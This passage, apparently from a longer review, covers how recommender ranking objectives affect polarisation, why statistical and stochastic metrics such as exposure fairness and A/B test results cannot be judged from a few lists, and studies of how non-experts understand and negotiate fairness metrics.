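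The control group in the Facebook study may also have been unusual, because Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation, an effect the original study had not taken into account. The normal algorithm may therefore have looked better than it was. This criticism concerns what people were exposed to, and does not show that the finding on polarisation was wrong.

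None of these experiments changed the feed for everybody. If one person gets a different ranking, politicians and journalists have no reason to write differently, and her friends keep sharing the same posts. A change to the whole platform could have larger effects, or effects in another direction, and experiments on individuals can't measure them.

### Who follows whom and what people post

Field experiments support the claim that changing the objective changes people's feeds. The stronger claim, that objectives and metrics matter more than any other design decision, is harder to support because there are several rival causes. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content, or that social media is a primary cause of polarisation.

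What people see may also depend on which accounts they choose to follow. Li and Gao write that about half of the candidate posts in the 2023 version of X's algorithm came from accounts the viewer followed. On YouTube, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues recall that many people had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations.

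But which accounts people follow depends partly on earlier rankings. In Gauthier's experiment, people who switched to the algorithm became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Everyone compared had started on the chronological feed and been randomly assigned to switch or stay, so the algorithm probably caused the difference. Asking people to reconsider whom they follow may have less influence. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on people who followed misinformation accounts, nudges did not change whom they followed.

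What a feed shows also depends on what people post, because a ranking can only select from existing posts. Brady points out that a small number of extreme users produce a disproportionate share of toxic posts. The ranking objective can also influence what people post, since those who see outrage rewarded may write more of it. Milli and colleagues note that even a chronological feed would then contain posts shaped by the engagement ranking, so comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's influence.

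The Prosocial Ranking Challenge allows a rough comparison between changing the order of posts and changing which posts are available. Moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down lowered polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding news without removing anything lowered it by 0.044. The difference between these effects isn't statistically significant, and it isn't obvious whether 15% more news is a bigger change than moving posts 15 places. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the order of posts matters more than which posts are available.

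### The interface, the training data and the business model

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six ranking and interface changes on the same simulated network, whose users were language models that could post, repost and follow one another. Even without an elaborate ranking algorithm, partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and the most partisan users got extra attention. The changes, which included chronological feeds, bridging feeds and hidden popularity counts, brought at most modest improvements, and some made matters worse.

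Larooij and Törnberg suggest that a feedback loop between emotional reposting and the growth of the follower network causes the problem. If so, changing the objective alone would leave the main cause in place. But language models playing partisans may behave more predictably than real people, so the simulation is better for showing that such a loop is possible than for estimating its strength on a real platform.

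None of the field experiments varied the data used to train the platform's models. In practice the data and the objective are hard to separate, because ranking posts by expected replies leads to more replies, which are then used to train the next model. Epstein's account of angry replies describes such a loop.

The effects of the business model are easier to separate from those of the objective. Brady's team had no advertising to sell, and their engagement feed still amplified outrage. Ownership alone doesn't explain X's political tilt either. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. A company's business model probably explains why it chooses engagement as an objective, but the objective can have these effects without that business model.

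Few studies vary the objective and another design choice in the same experiment, such as by combining two rankings with two interfaces. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) considers two of the causes together, but examines their effects on the visibility of posts and creators. Cost is one obstacle. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and the effects they measured were still barely detectable. Measuring how much a ranking's effect depends on the interface would take about four times as many participants as measuring the ranking's effect alone to the same precision. Meta's test of its Reels survey model covered over 10 million users, so a large platform could run such an experiment far more easily than outside researchers.

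## Why recommender metrics cannot be checked by looking at a few recommendations

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a tiny average fall in polarisation only by comparing thousands of people. No participant could have noticed it by reading her own feed. Anyone who helps review a recommender will have the same difficulty with many of its metrics.

Ekstrand and colleagues call these metrics statistical and sometimes stochastic. A statistical metric, such as average nDCG over 10,000 users, describes a whole collection of users, items or lists rather than any one of them, so a few lists are too small a sample to check it. A stochastic process can give different outputs for the same input, so a reviewer who sees a new list on her second visit can't tell whether the system has changed or the list differs by chance.

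### Chance in the evaluation

An offline score depends partly on which users are in the test. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) tested on 1,500 users whether a newer algorithm should replace an older one. On the main accuracy metric, the newer one averaged 0.061 and the older one 0.057. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. Scores also varied widely between users. With the newer algorithm, the median user scored only 0.021, and at least a tenth of users scored practically zero. A reviewer from that tenth would think the system useless, while one from the highest-scoring tenth would see lists that scored nearly three times the average or better.

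Scores also vary by chance with how developers split the data. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) repeated a comparison on five random splits of the same data, and the scores varied so much that the winner on one split might not really be the best. *Time to Split* (2025) suggests repeating a random split several times and reporting the average and variation.

Training usually starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained the same models ten times on the same data, changing only the seed. Their overlap scores imply that the same person's top-ten lists from two runs shared only about one book for the least stable combination of method and dataset, and nearly nine films for the most stable.

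Such differences may not show up in the metric. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, trained a model twice on people's visits to places in New York, changing only the random seed. Precision differed by 0.1% between the two runs, yet the two lists of 20 places shared only about three. A panel of non-experts could easily praise one version and reject the other. The difference they noticed would be real, but they would be wrong to attribute it to the design. The lists can be just as sensitive to the data. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), changing a single recorded action by one user altered the top-ten lists of all users.

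The metric can also change with the random seed. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) tried many seeds for one neural model, and the model's mean reciprocal rank ranged from 0.159 to 0.250. With the seed from its creators' code, it had scored 0.183. A researcher could therefore produce an impressive improvement by trying seeds until one scores well. Most studies report a single run, according to Said and colleagues, so readers can't tell how much luck contributed to the result.

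### Exposure and the two-song example

Live services also randomize some recommendations on purpose. A service that only showed items it already rates highly would get no evidence about whether people might like the others, so it may sometimes move a little-known item up the list to see who clicks on it, which is called exploration. A listener who finds a strange song in her recommendations can't tell whether the model predicted her taste wrongly or the service is gathering information.

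Fairness to providers is another reason to randomise. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a ranking hands out attention unevenly even when the items are equally good. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure by adding up, over all positions j:

exposure = Σ (probability that the item is in position j) × (attention that position j receives)

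Suppose songs A and B suit a request equally well, and that first place is worth 1 and second place 0.5. The table compares three ways of ordering them.

| Policy | Expected exposure of A and B over 1,000 lists | Expected exposure of A over 10 lists | Standard deviation over 10 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1,000 and 500 | 10 | 0 |
| A first 60% of the time | 800 and 700 | 8 | 0.8 |
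| Fair coin | 750 and 750 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

With the fixed order, A gets twice as much exposure as B. Each of the 1,000 lists looks reasonable on its own, so the inequality is visible only when exposure is added up across all of them.

Over 1,000 lists, the standard deviation for the fair coin is about 8, so a total of 800 would be strong evidence against it. Over ten lists, the totals for the fair coin and the 60/40 policy differ by 0.5 on average, which is less than the ordinary variation. If a reviewer flagged any policy that put A first at least six times in ten, she would wrongly flag the fair coin 38% of the time and miss the 60/40 policy 37% of the time. She would need about 200 lists for a reasonably reliable test.

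Even 200 visits by the same person might not be enough. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same list again. This makes the service less confusing but hides the randomness. The reviewer would see A first on all 200 visits and conclude that the order was fixed, even though half of the other users saw B first.

Singh and Joachims also show how a small difference in relevance can become a large difference in exposure. In their example, a job site ranks three men, relevant to 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, above three women, relevant to 77%, 76% and 75%. If attention falls with position as it does in nDCG, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less. (The paper says 30%, apparently because the difference of 0.32 was treated as a percentage.) Requiring equal average exposure produced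 a random mixture of two fixed rankings and reduced the list's usefulness by only about 0.4%. An employer who saw one of those two rankings could not tell from it whether the mixture was fair.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose a stricter rule for individual items. Items that are equally relevant to a request should have equal expected exposure, which is the average attention an item gets when the system answers the same request many times. Any fixed order breaks this rule when two items are equally relevant, because one of them has to come first. Diaz and colleagues measure the departure from the rule by squaring the difference between each item's exposure and its target, then adding up the squares. The target for each song is 0.75 per list, so the fixed order scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.125, the 60/40 policy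 0.005 and the fair coin 0. The measure also takes account of how much attention goes to relevant items, because a service that shuffled its whole catalogue would spread attention evenly but give people mostly things they didn't want.

A system can also share out exposure without randomizing its rankings. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) describe a system that tracks how much attention each item has received and how relevant it has been. It then reorders each new ranking to bring attention into proportion with relevance, while limiting how much quality the ranking loses. A song that comes second today can come first tomorrow. Diaz and colleagues object that this could make up for an item's missed exposure by showing it to the wrong audience. For example, a folk song that folk listeners rarely saw might get its extra exposure from people who wanted jazz.

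Under either approach, an evaluator needs many rankings. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared test in which search systems had to produce several rankings for each query, rather than one as in earlier tests in the series. The attention values are also estimates. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position would suggest. Non-experts may be able to help here, because they can see when one album cover is much brighter than the rest.

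### When early luck compounds

When people's reactions affect later rankings, collecting more lists doesn't always give a clearer picture, as it would with independent coin tosses. Suppose two equally good posts start with one like each, and every reader likes one of them, with probability proportional to each post's likes so far. After 100 readers, every split from 1 against 101 to 101 against 1 is equally likely. About half the time, one post will have at least three times as many likes as the other. Counting the likes more carefully would measure this gap precisely, but it wouldn't show that rerunning the process could produce the opposite result.

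Researchers can study this kind of luck by running the same system several times in parallel. AEA RCT Registry's *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026) describes a plan to do this on a Bluesky news feed with about 9,000 users. The researchers assign each user to one of nine groups, with three separate copies for each of three ranking rules. If a post gets much more exposure in one copy than in another under the same rule, the rule can't explain the difference.

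They also measure how concentrated attention is among posts of similar quality, and suspect that ranking rules that spread attention more evenly may make each post's success less predictable. If so, a design team that asked for less concentration might have to accept that luck plays a larger part in which posts succeed. The ranking changes were due to run from June to September 2026, and the registration, last updated in June, contains no results.

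### Why small effects need large tests

An A/B test needs enough users for a real effect to stand out from chance. Suppose 5.0% of users click on a recommendation and a new version would raise this to 5.1%. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule, where p is the starting rate and δ is the change to detect:

users per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

This test needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000 users per group, or about 1.5 million in total. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, which is called its statistical power.

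Larger effects take far fewer users to detect, because the number required falls with the square of the effect, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) explains. Detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.5% takes about 30,000 users per group, and detecting a rise to 6.0% takes 7,600. But companies often test small changes to limit risk, according to *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), so many results are inconclusive. Analysts can get more precise results by looking only at cases where the two versions would have produced different outputs, but finding all of these cases takes considerable resources.

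People who run tests professionally also use samples that are too small. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a test that had about 80 users per version but needed roughly 41,600. They also found misunderstandings of basic statistics among companies that sell testing tools.

A test with too few users can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. If the rise from 5.0% to 5.1% is real but each group has only 76,000 users, the measured rise must be at least about 0.22 percentage points to be significant. Any significant increase will therefore be at least twice the true effect. This overestimation is called the "winner's curse". *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a correction that moves the estimates for apparent winners towards what earlier experiments suggest.

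Sample size is a particular problem for participatory design, because Ekstrand and colleagues expect it to start with small systems. A reading service with 2,000 pupils could put 1,000 in each group, which is enough to detect a rise in the share of pupils who click from 5% to about 8%, but not a much smaller one. But a service of that size has less reason to care about tiny effects, since a rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean two more pupils clicking.

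Statistical significance also doesn't mean anyone would notice the difference. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz compare two pairs of search systems. In one pair, the average difference of 0.003 was significant, but the scores never differed by more than 0.04 on any query, so users would probably not have noticed. In the other, the average difference of 0.06 was not significant, although the difference on individual queries ranged from −0.6 to 0.4. A person who tried both systems in the second pair might well strongly prefer one, depending on what she searched for.

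### What a person can judge directly

Many development teams already look through their own recommendations for obvious faults. Ekstrand and colleagues want more kinds of people to do this, since a teacher or a songwriter may notice faults that an engineer would miss. The table shows which questions such a reviewer can answer by looking at a few lists and which need other evidence.

| Question | Can she tell from a few lists? | Useful further evidence |
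|---|---|---|
| Is this item unsuitable for a child? | Yes | A second opinion in doubtful cases |
| Is the screen confusing? | Yes, for herself | Watching other people use it |
| Does the list feel varied? | Yes, for her own list | Asking people with other tastes |
| How often do unsuitable items appear? | No | A count over many randomly chosen lists |
| Do equally good songs get equal exposure? | No | The rankings that many people received for the same request |
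| Does a change help most users or only a few? | No | Scores for many users under both versions |
| Would other posts have succeeded with a different start? | No | Parallel copies of the system |

A single unsuitable item proves that the system can recommend one, which may be enough to reject a service for young children. But finding none proves very little. If a reviewer checks ten randomly chosen lists and finds nothing unsuitable, about a quarter of all lists could still contain something unsuitable, because at that rate ten clean lists in a row would occur about one time in 20. After 100 clean lists, the rate could still be 3%.

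The recommendations a reviewer sees reflect her past activity, so they are not a random sample of what the system shows. A panel of adults using their own accounts might never see what it shows to a 12-year-old.

### Showing uncertainty to non-experts

Better displays could make some of these properties visible. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz recommend reporting how widely scores vary as well as the average, for example with histograms, scores for the bottom and top tenth of users, and charts of how many users a change helps or hurts. They intend these tools mainly for researchers and developers, so a design team would still have to find out which ones its other members understand.

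One simple adaptation is to give counts of people instead of percentages, which is called a frequency format. Psychologists have found that many people reason more accurately about risks in this form. A rise from 5.0% to 5.1% becomes "50 people in every 1,000 clicked before, and 51 do now", which also shows how small the change is.

Repeated draws can show the effect of chance without any formula. A screen could show batch after batch of ten lists for songs A and B and mark how often A came first in each batch. About nine batches in ten would fall between three and seven with the fair coin, and between four and eight with the 60/40 policy, so a viewer would see the two sets of marks largely overlap. With 1,000 lists per batch, the marks would gather around 500 and 600 and hardly ever overlap. Designers call animated displays of this kind hypothetical outcome plots.

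Simulated outcomes could show the same information from a provider's side. A songwriter may not know whether a disparity score of 0.005 is acceptable, but she could see from 20 simulated months under each policy how often her song would get less than half of the exposure, and by how much. For a system with feedback, the display could show several simulated histories side by side. These simulations depend on assumptions about how listeners behave, which Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz count as another source of uncertainty.

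Repeating a draw also can't show whether the people who built the display chose the right values, because it reveals only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If they set second place to 0.5 but listeners actually pay it 90% as much attention as first place, the fixed order gives A and B 1,000 and 900 instead of 1,000 and 500, and the case for randomising is much weaker. Reviewers therefore need to be able to change the assumptions as well as rerun the draw.

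## What non-experts understand and choose when shown statistical metrics

Most tests of whether people without technical training can use statistical metrics are about fairness in hiring, lending or child welfare. The systems in these tests make yes-or-no decisions about people, so their metrics are simpler than the exposure metrics for a ranked list. People who struggle with the simpler metrics would probably struggle more with ranking metrics.

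### Fairness metrics on one set of counts

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. An employer's software makes these decisions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, gets an offer | 48 | 32 |
| Qualified, gets no offer | 12 | 8 |
| Unqualified, gets an offer | 8 | 12 |
| Unqualified, gets no offer | 32 | 48 |

Whether the software is fair depends on the definition. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, list these among the best-known ones:

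- **Demographic parity:** the same share of each group gets an offer. The software fails, because 56% of men and 44% of women get one.
- **Equal opportunity:** the same share of qualified people in each group gets an offer. The software passes, with 80% for both.
- **Predictive equality:** the same share of unqualified people in each group gets an offer. The software passes, with 20% for both.
- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold. The software passes.
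- **Outcome test:** among those who get offers, the same share of each group is qualified. The software fails, with 86% for men and 73% for women.

When one group has a larger share of qualified people, under equalized odds that group gets offers at a higher rate, as long as the software is more likely to select qualified people than unqualified ones. Demographic parity requires equal rates, so better software would not remove the conflict, and somebody has to decide which definition matters more.

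Three further metrics use finer comparisons between people. Conditional statistical parity applies demographic parity only among people who share a relevant feature, such as type of job. Counterfactual fairness measures whether a person's result would stay the same if, say, only their gender were different. Consistency measures whether similar people get the same result.

### How much people understand

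Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, described a fairness rule in plain language and asked nine questions about how to apply it. In their first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity and averaged 6.2 correct answers. The 57 who said they had relied at least partly on their own idea of fairness averaged about 4.8, compared with 7.1 for those who said they had used only the rule.

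The second survey randomly assigned each of 349 people one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false-positive rates (predictive equality) or equal false-negative rates (equal opportunity). The average score was 53%, which may not be much better than guessing, since seven of the nine original questions offered only two answers. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school.

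The false-negative rule was the hardest to understand, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity after adjusting for education. It compares the shares of qualified people the employer rejects in each group, and several participants could not see why an employer would reject qualified people. Some of the difficulty may come from the wording. In the table above, the software rejects 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, and it might be easier to follow the same rule if told that 80% of each group get an offer. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because answers about this rule were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only four of the nine questions.

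People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Saha and colleagues worry that people who don't understand a metric will be the least likely to protest against it. The second survey supports this only weakly, with a correlation of −0.11 between understanding and liking. Still, a design team shouldn't take approval of a metric as a sign that people understand it.

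A newer study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a dashboard for software that recommends vacancies to job seekers. The 70 participants, half job seekers and half human resources employees, saw four fairness metrics and an overall score that combined them. The researchers used synthetic data with deliberate biases, so they could check the answers. When asked which group fared worst on an attribute of their choice, 42 participants answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female").

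The participants did much worse on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics worked. The median score was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% after about 17 minutes of use. Most of the marks concerned the overall score and only 16% explicitly concerned the definitions of the metrics, so the result partly reflects how complicated the dashboard was. Time spent on the tasks predicted who found the disadvantaged group, but scores on this test did not. The dashboard shows each group's score against a coloured scale, so a patient user can find the worst one without knowing what the score means.

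Confidence was a poor guide to understanding in both studies. In Saha's second survey, confidence was unrelated to people's scores. Among Verheyden's participants, confidence correlated at 0.26 with measured understanding and at 0.51 with self-reported prior familiarity with fairness metrics. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

Even specialists can get the direction of a metric wrong. The dashboard's "impact ratio" divides a group's rate of suggestions by the rate for the most favoured group, so a ratio near 1, the maximum, means nearly equal treatment. Yet the paper's example of a mistaken belief is that a high ratio means a fair system.

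Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into such tools and giving more weight to the opinions of people who do well on them. Designers could use the quizzes to find out which explanations need work. Weighting opinions by quiz score is more questionable, because Saha's results suggest that it would reduce the influence of people with less education, who may be among those most affected by automated hiring.

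### What people choose

In the *EARN Fairness* study, 18 people without AI training each spent an hour with software that used text, charts and examples of individual applicants to explain eight metrics for a credit-rating model. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although AI researchers use it most.

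Supporters of conditional statistical parity wanted to compare similar applicants, and one said that managers should be compared with other managers. Another participant objected that credit history and employment can themselves depend on age, so comparing only people with similar records could hide unfairness. A third noticed that changing an applicant's personal characteristics hardly affected the model's predictions, even though age groups had clearly different results.

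These are serious technical objections. A model that never uses gender automatically passes this version of the counterfactual test, since changing the gender on the form can't change the result. It could still reject far more women than men by relying on other features that differ between them. Some lay participants can evidently find real weaknesses in a metric when they have time to explore it, although the metrics were popular despite both objections.

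Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more freedom in a similar credit scenario. Participants chose which of 20 features to check for unfairness, picked a metric for each and could invent their own. The researchers recruited 30 people but included only 26 in the analysis, because the other four wanted to judge the model by the information it used rather than by its results.

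These 26 people chose many features that discrimination law does not protect. Each person chose six features on average, and together they chose every feature except the size of the loan. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status (21 people each) and age (20). Fifteen people also wanted to check whether the model treated applicants differently depending on their telephone record, which one participant called "just nonsense" as a basis for credit.

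Twenty participants chose different metrics for different features. Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice for age, because participants thought age should make no difference to the result. Equalized odds was the most common choice for foreign workers, since it covers both qualified and unqualified applicants. Across 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times and a custom metric 28 times, and they never chose demographic parity.

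Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones. For example, some people wanted equal opportunity for qualified applicants together with counterfactual fairness for each individual. The software could not calculate custom metrics, so the researchers recorded them in words. Participants never saw whether the model met their definition, or whether the metrics they had combined could be satisfied together. Ten people also changed their priorities during the session, so their first answers were not settled.

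Demographic parity may be unpopular because it ignores what causes a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people rated three models: one that raised both groups to the level of the better-performing group, one that brought both to the average, and one that left the difference in place. Their judgments depended on how large the difference was and what they thought had caused it.

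Preferences may also depend on the setting. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about software that helps hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Participants slightly preferred equalized odds to demographic parity and to hiding sensitive features from the model. This makes sense for a system in which a false alarm can put a family under investigation and a missed case can leave a child in danger. But the study offered fewer group metrics than the credit studies, so the setting may not explain why participants chose differently. When participants compared individual cases, they rarely agreed on which ones the software should treat alike.

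### How much unfairness people accept

Participants in the credit studies also set fairness thresholds, the largest differences they would still accept. In *EARN Fairness*, the average limit for a difference between groups was about 9 percentage points, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 30. Average limits were stricter in the later study, at 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds for foreign workers. AI developers often allow 10%, and a common legal benchmark in the US allows 20%.

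These numbers are not directly comparable, however, because the US benchmark is a ratio. It requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's. In the hiring example, the women's rate is 79% of the men's, so a gap of 12 percentage points narrowly fails. If only 10% of men got offers, the benchmark would allow a gap of just two points, and a limit of six points would be more lenient than the legal one.

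The participants may also have been strict because they saw no downside. The researchers asked what "maximum level of unfairness" they would accept, without mentioning that a strict limit might mean fewer loans or less accurate predictions. With small groups, a fair model could also easily exceed a 5% limit by chance. In a group of 20 applicants, a single decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points. The model's test data contained only 200 applicants, and some of the groups were much smaller.

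### How three teams agreed

After the individual sessions, Luo and colleagues sorted the 18 participants into three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences. One person missed the team session. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a metric, without help from the researchers.

The first team used majority votes to discard the less popular metrics, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member argued that group metrics could favour one of two people with identical finances. Another replied that looking only at individuals would be selfish. They settled on conditional statistical parity for routine checks and counterfactual fairness as a second check when someone complained.

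Members of the second team first defended their favourite metrics, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result, so they combined conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics. Two people dominated the third team's debate, and that team chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams therefore reached agreement by combining metrics. This shows that lay people can negotiate about statistical definitions and turn them into a workable procedure, such as the first team's rule for complaints. But combining metrics let the teams avoid part of the disagreement. If a change to the model improved one of their metrics and worsened another, they would have to negotiate again.

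### Professionals also find it hard to choose

Choosing a metric isn't easy, even for people trained in recommender systems. *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023) studied how practitioners pick metrics that suit their own systems. Its interviews with 15 machine learning practitioners at Spotify used a decision tree that led from a possible harm to a type of metric. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), reports the interviews in detail.

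Some practitioners could not decide whose fairness to measure. One worried that recommendations might reinforce stereotypes about countries, which could harm both the artists from those countries and the listeners. Others struggled to choose between measuring how often a group's items appeared and how highly the system ranked them.

Four people said choosing between group and individual fairness was one of the easiest steps, yet each picked the option that seemed to fit their problem less well. One wanted to compare artists from different countries, which calls for a group metric, but chose an individual one. Another practitioner followed the path with the most familiar business vocabulary, partly because it would be easier to get a product manager to support it.

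Smith concludes that a single problem often has several equally suitable metrics, which weakens the argument that professionals should choose because they know the right answer. The Spotify interviews didn't include a comprehension test, so they can't show whether practitioners understand metrics better than Saha's participants did. Practitioners do have one clear advantage in that they can ask colleagues what the company's data can measure. Many of them wanted this kind of help and were uncomfortable deciding alone.

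### Explaining a metric or inferring it

Explaining metrics directly to non-experts demands a lot of them. Eight of the 18 people in *EARN Fairness* found the software mentally taxing, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting". In the later credit study, sessions lasted nearly two hours, and nine of the 26 participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Luo and colleagues report that everyone understood the metrics correctly in the end. They judged this from what people said while working and from their answers to follow-up questions, a less strict check than a scored test.

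Alternatively, researchers can infer people's preferences indirectly by asking which of two models seems fairer, how they would divide money between loan applicants, or whether particular decisions look fair. The researchers then work out which metric best matches the answers. Participants need no knowledge of statistics, but they may never learn which metric the researchers attributed to them.

The inference can also be wrong. Suppose someone sees the hiring decisions in the table above next to a version that makes offers to 56 men and 56 women, and prefers the second. She may want equal rates for men and women, or she may just like that 12 more people get jobs. And if the researchers' list contains only standard metrics, someone who wants a combination will be assigned the closest one. Custom metrics made up more than a fifth of the pairings in the later credit study, so this could misrepresent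 many people.

Explaining metrics directly can also influence people's answers. Participants who invented metrics mostly recombined the ones the software had just shown them, and they might have asked for something quite different if they had started from their own experience. It would be reasonable to start with indirect questions, provided that participants then see the metric inferred from their answers applied to new cases and can reject it.

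### From yes-or-no decisions to ranked lists

Nearly every step of these exercises is harder with recommenders. Equal opportunity requires knowing who is qualified, which the credit data provides by labeling each applicant a good or bad risk. Smith and Beattie (2022) point out in *RecSys Fairness Metrics* that recommenders rarely have such a "ground truth" and usually treat engagement as a sign of success. But there is no engagement data for songs a listener has never heard.

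A yes-or-no metric also doesn't account for the order of a list. A job site could suggest a vacancy to the same share of men and women, satisfying demographic parity, but put it first for men and tenth for women. If attention falls with position at the rate used in nDCG, women would give the vacancy 29% as much attention as men. Verheyden's dashboard could not show this difference, because it records only whether the software suggested a vacancy. Luo and colleagues cite one earlier study of people's preferences about fair ranking, which concerned scholarships.

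Recommenders also affect several groups at once, such as artists and listeners, but participants in the credit studies considered only fairness between loan applicants. Each applicant received a single decision, whereas an artist's exposure builds up over thousands of recommendation lists.

The samples also limit the findings. The studies with the richest discussions had only 12, 18 and 26 participants, and 29 of the 30 people recruited for the 2026 credit study had a university degree. Since Saha's respondents with degrees understood the rules better, a more representative group would probably need more help.

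Choosing a metric is also easier than checking its validity. A participant may have good reasons for wanting equal exposure for artists and still not notice that the metric counts a song in 50th place as exposure. Researchers could test this by giving people several metrics, some with deliberate flaws, and seeing which they reject. Verheyden's team did something similar by building biases into the data, but they put no deliberate errors in the metrics.

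## Workshops in which stakeholders designed recommender metrics

A few research teams have asked people to use their own experience of a recommender, instead of a prepared list of metrics, to work out what it should measure, though someone still has to turn each idea into a formula.

### Creators and dating-app users

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups with 13 providers. Six post content on sites such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven use dating apps, which recommend their profiles to other people. Each group had three or four members and met once, for 90 minutes. The paper doesn't report participants' training in statistics or computing, but most were unsure how recommenders work, so they were probably non-experts.

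The participants first described how the platforms had treated them unfairly, without a definition of fairness to guide them. Each group then picked a platform that everyone knew and wrote down goals for it. Finally, each person proposed at least one metric, including the data it would need, the groups to compare and the result that would count as fair.

Creators mostly complained that too few people saw their work, while dating-app users' main complaint was that the wrong people saw their profiles. A woman who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men, and another user received a racist message from someone outside the preferences he had set. A metric that treated every view as a benefit would count both cases as successes.

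The table gives five of the metrics they came up with.

| What to measure | When the participant would call it fair | What the formula still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of creators from different demographic groups | Group averages are within 5% of each other | A definition of exposure and a minimum group size |
| How much of its intended audience a dating profile reaches | At least 50–60% | A time period |
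| Variety among the profiles shown to a user | At least 50% diversity for every user | A scale for diversity |
| Share of a feed that comes from small accounts | No limit reported | A definition of "small" and a target |
| Profiles shown to a user that can't be a match | No limit reported | A maximum |

The second metric would fail in any large city. Suppose 20,000 women are looking for men and 20,000 men are looking for women. If every man's profile has to reach half of the women, the average woman has to look through 10,000 profiles, which takes 200 days at 50 a day. The metric also doesn't quite match the complaint behind it, because a profile could reach 60% of its intended audience and still appear to thousands of other people. A better measure would be the share of a profile's viewers who belong to its intended audience, which an app could raise without showing anyone more profiles.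 An engineer could suggest this change, but might never have heard about the problem without the focus group.

### Testing the 5% rule

The rule about group averages came from a creator of movement videos with more than 10,000 followers. As a formula, it is:

gap = highest group average − lowest group average

Under one metric, the system is fair if the gap in "exposure percentage" between groups of creators is no more than 5%. A programmer could not apply this yet, because "exposure percentage" could mean the share of a creator's followers who see a typical post or the share of all users who do. The 5% could also mean percentage points or a relative difference. If a typical post reaches 2% of followers in one group and 6% in another, the groups are within five percentage points of each other, although one gets three times as much exposure.

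Suppose exposure means the share of followers who see a typical post, and 5% means five percentage points. As in the credit studies, a fair system can then fail by chance when the groups are small. If individual creators' exposure has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two group averages is:

10 × √(2 / creators per group)

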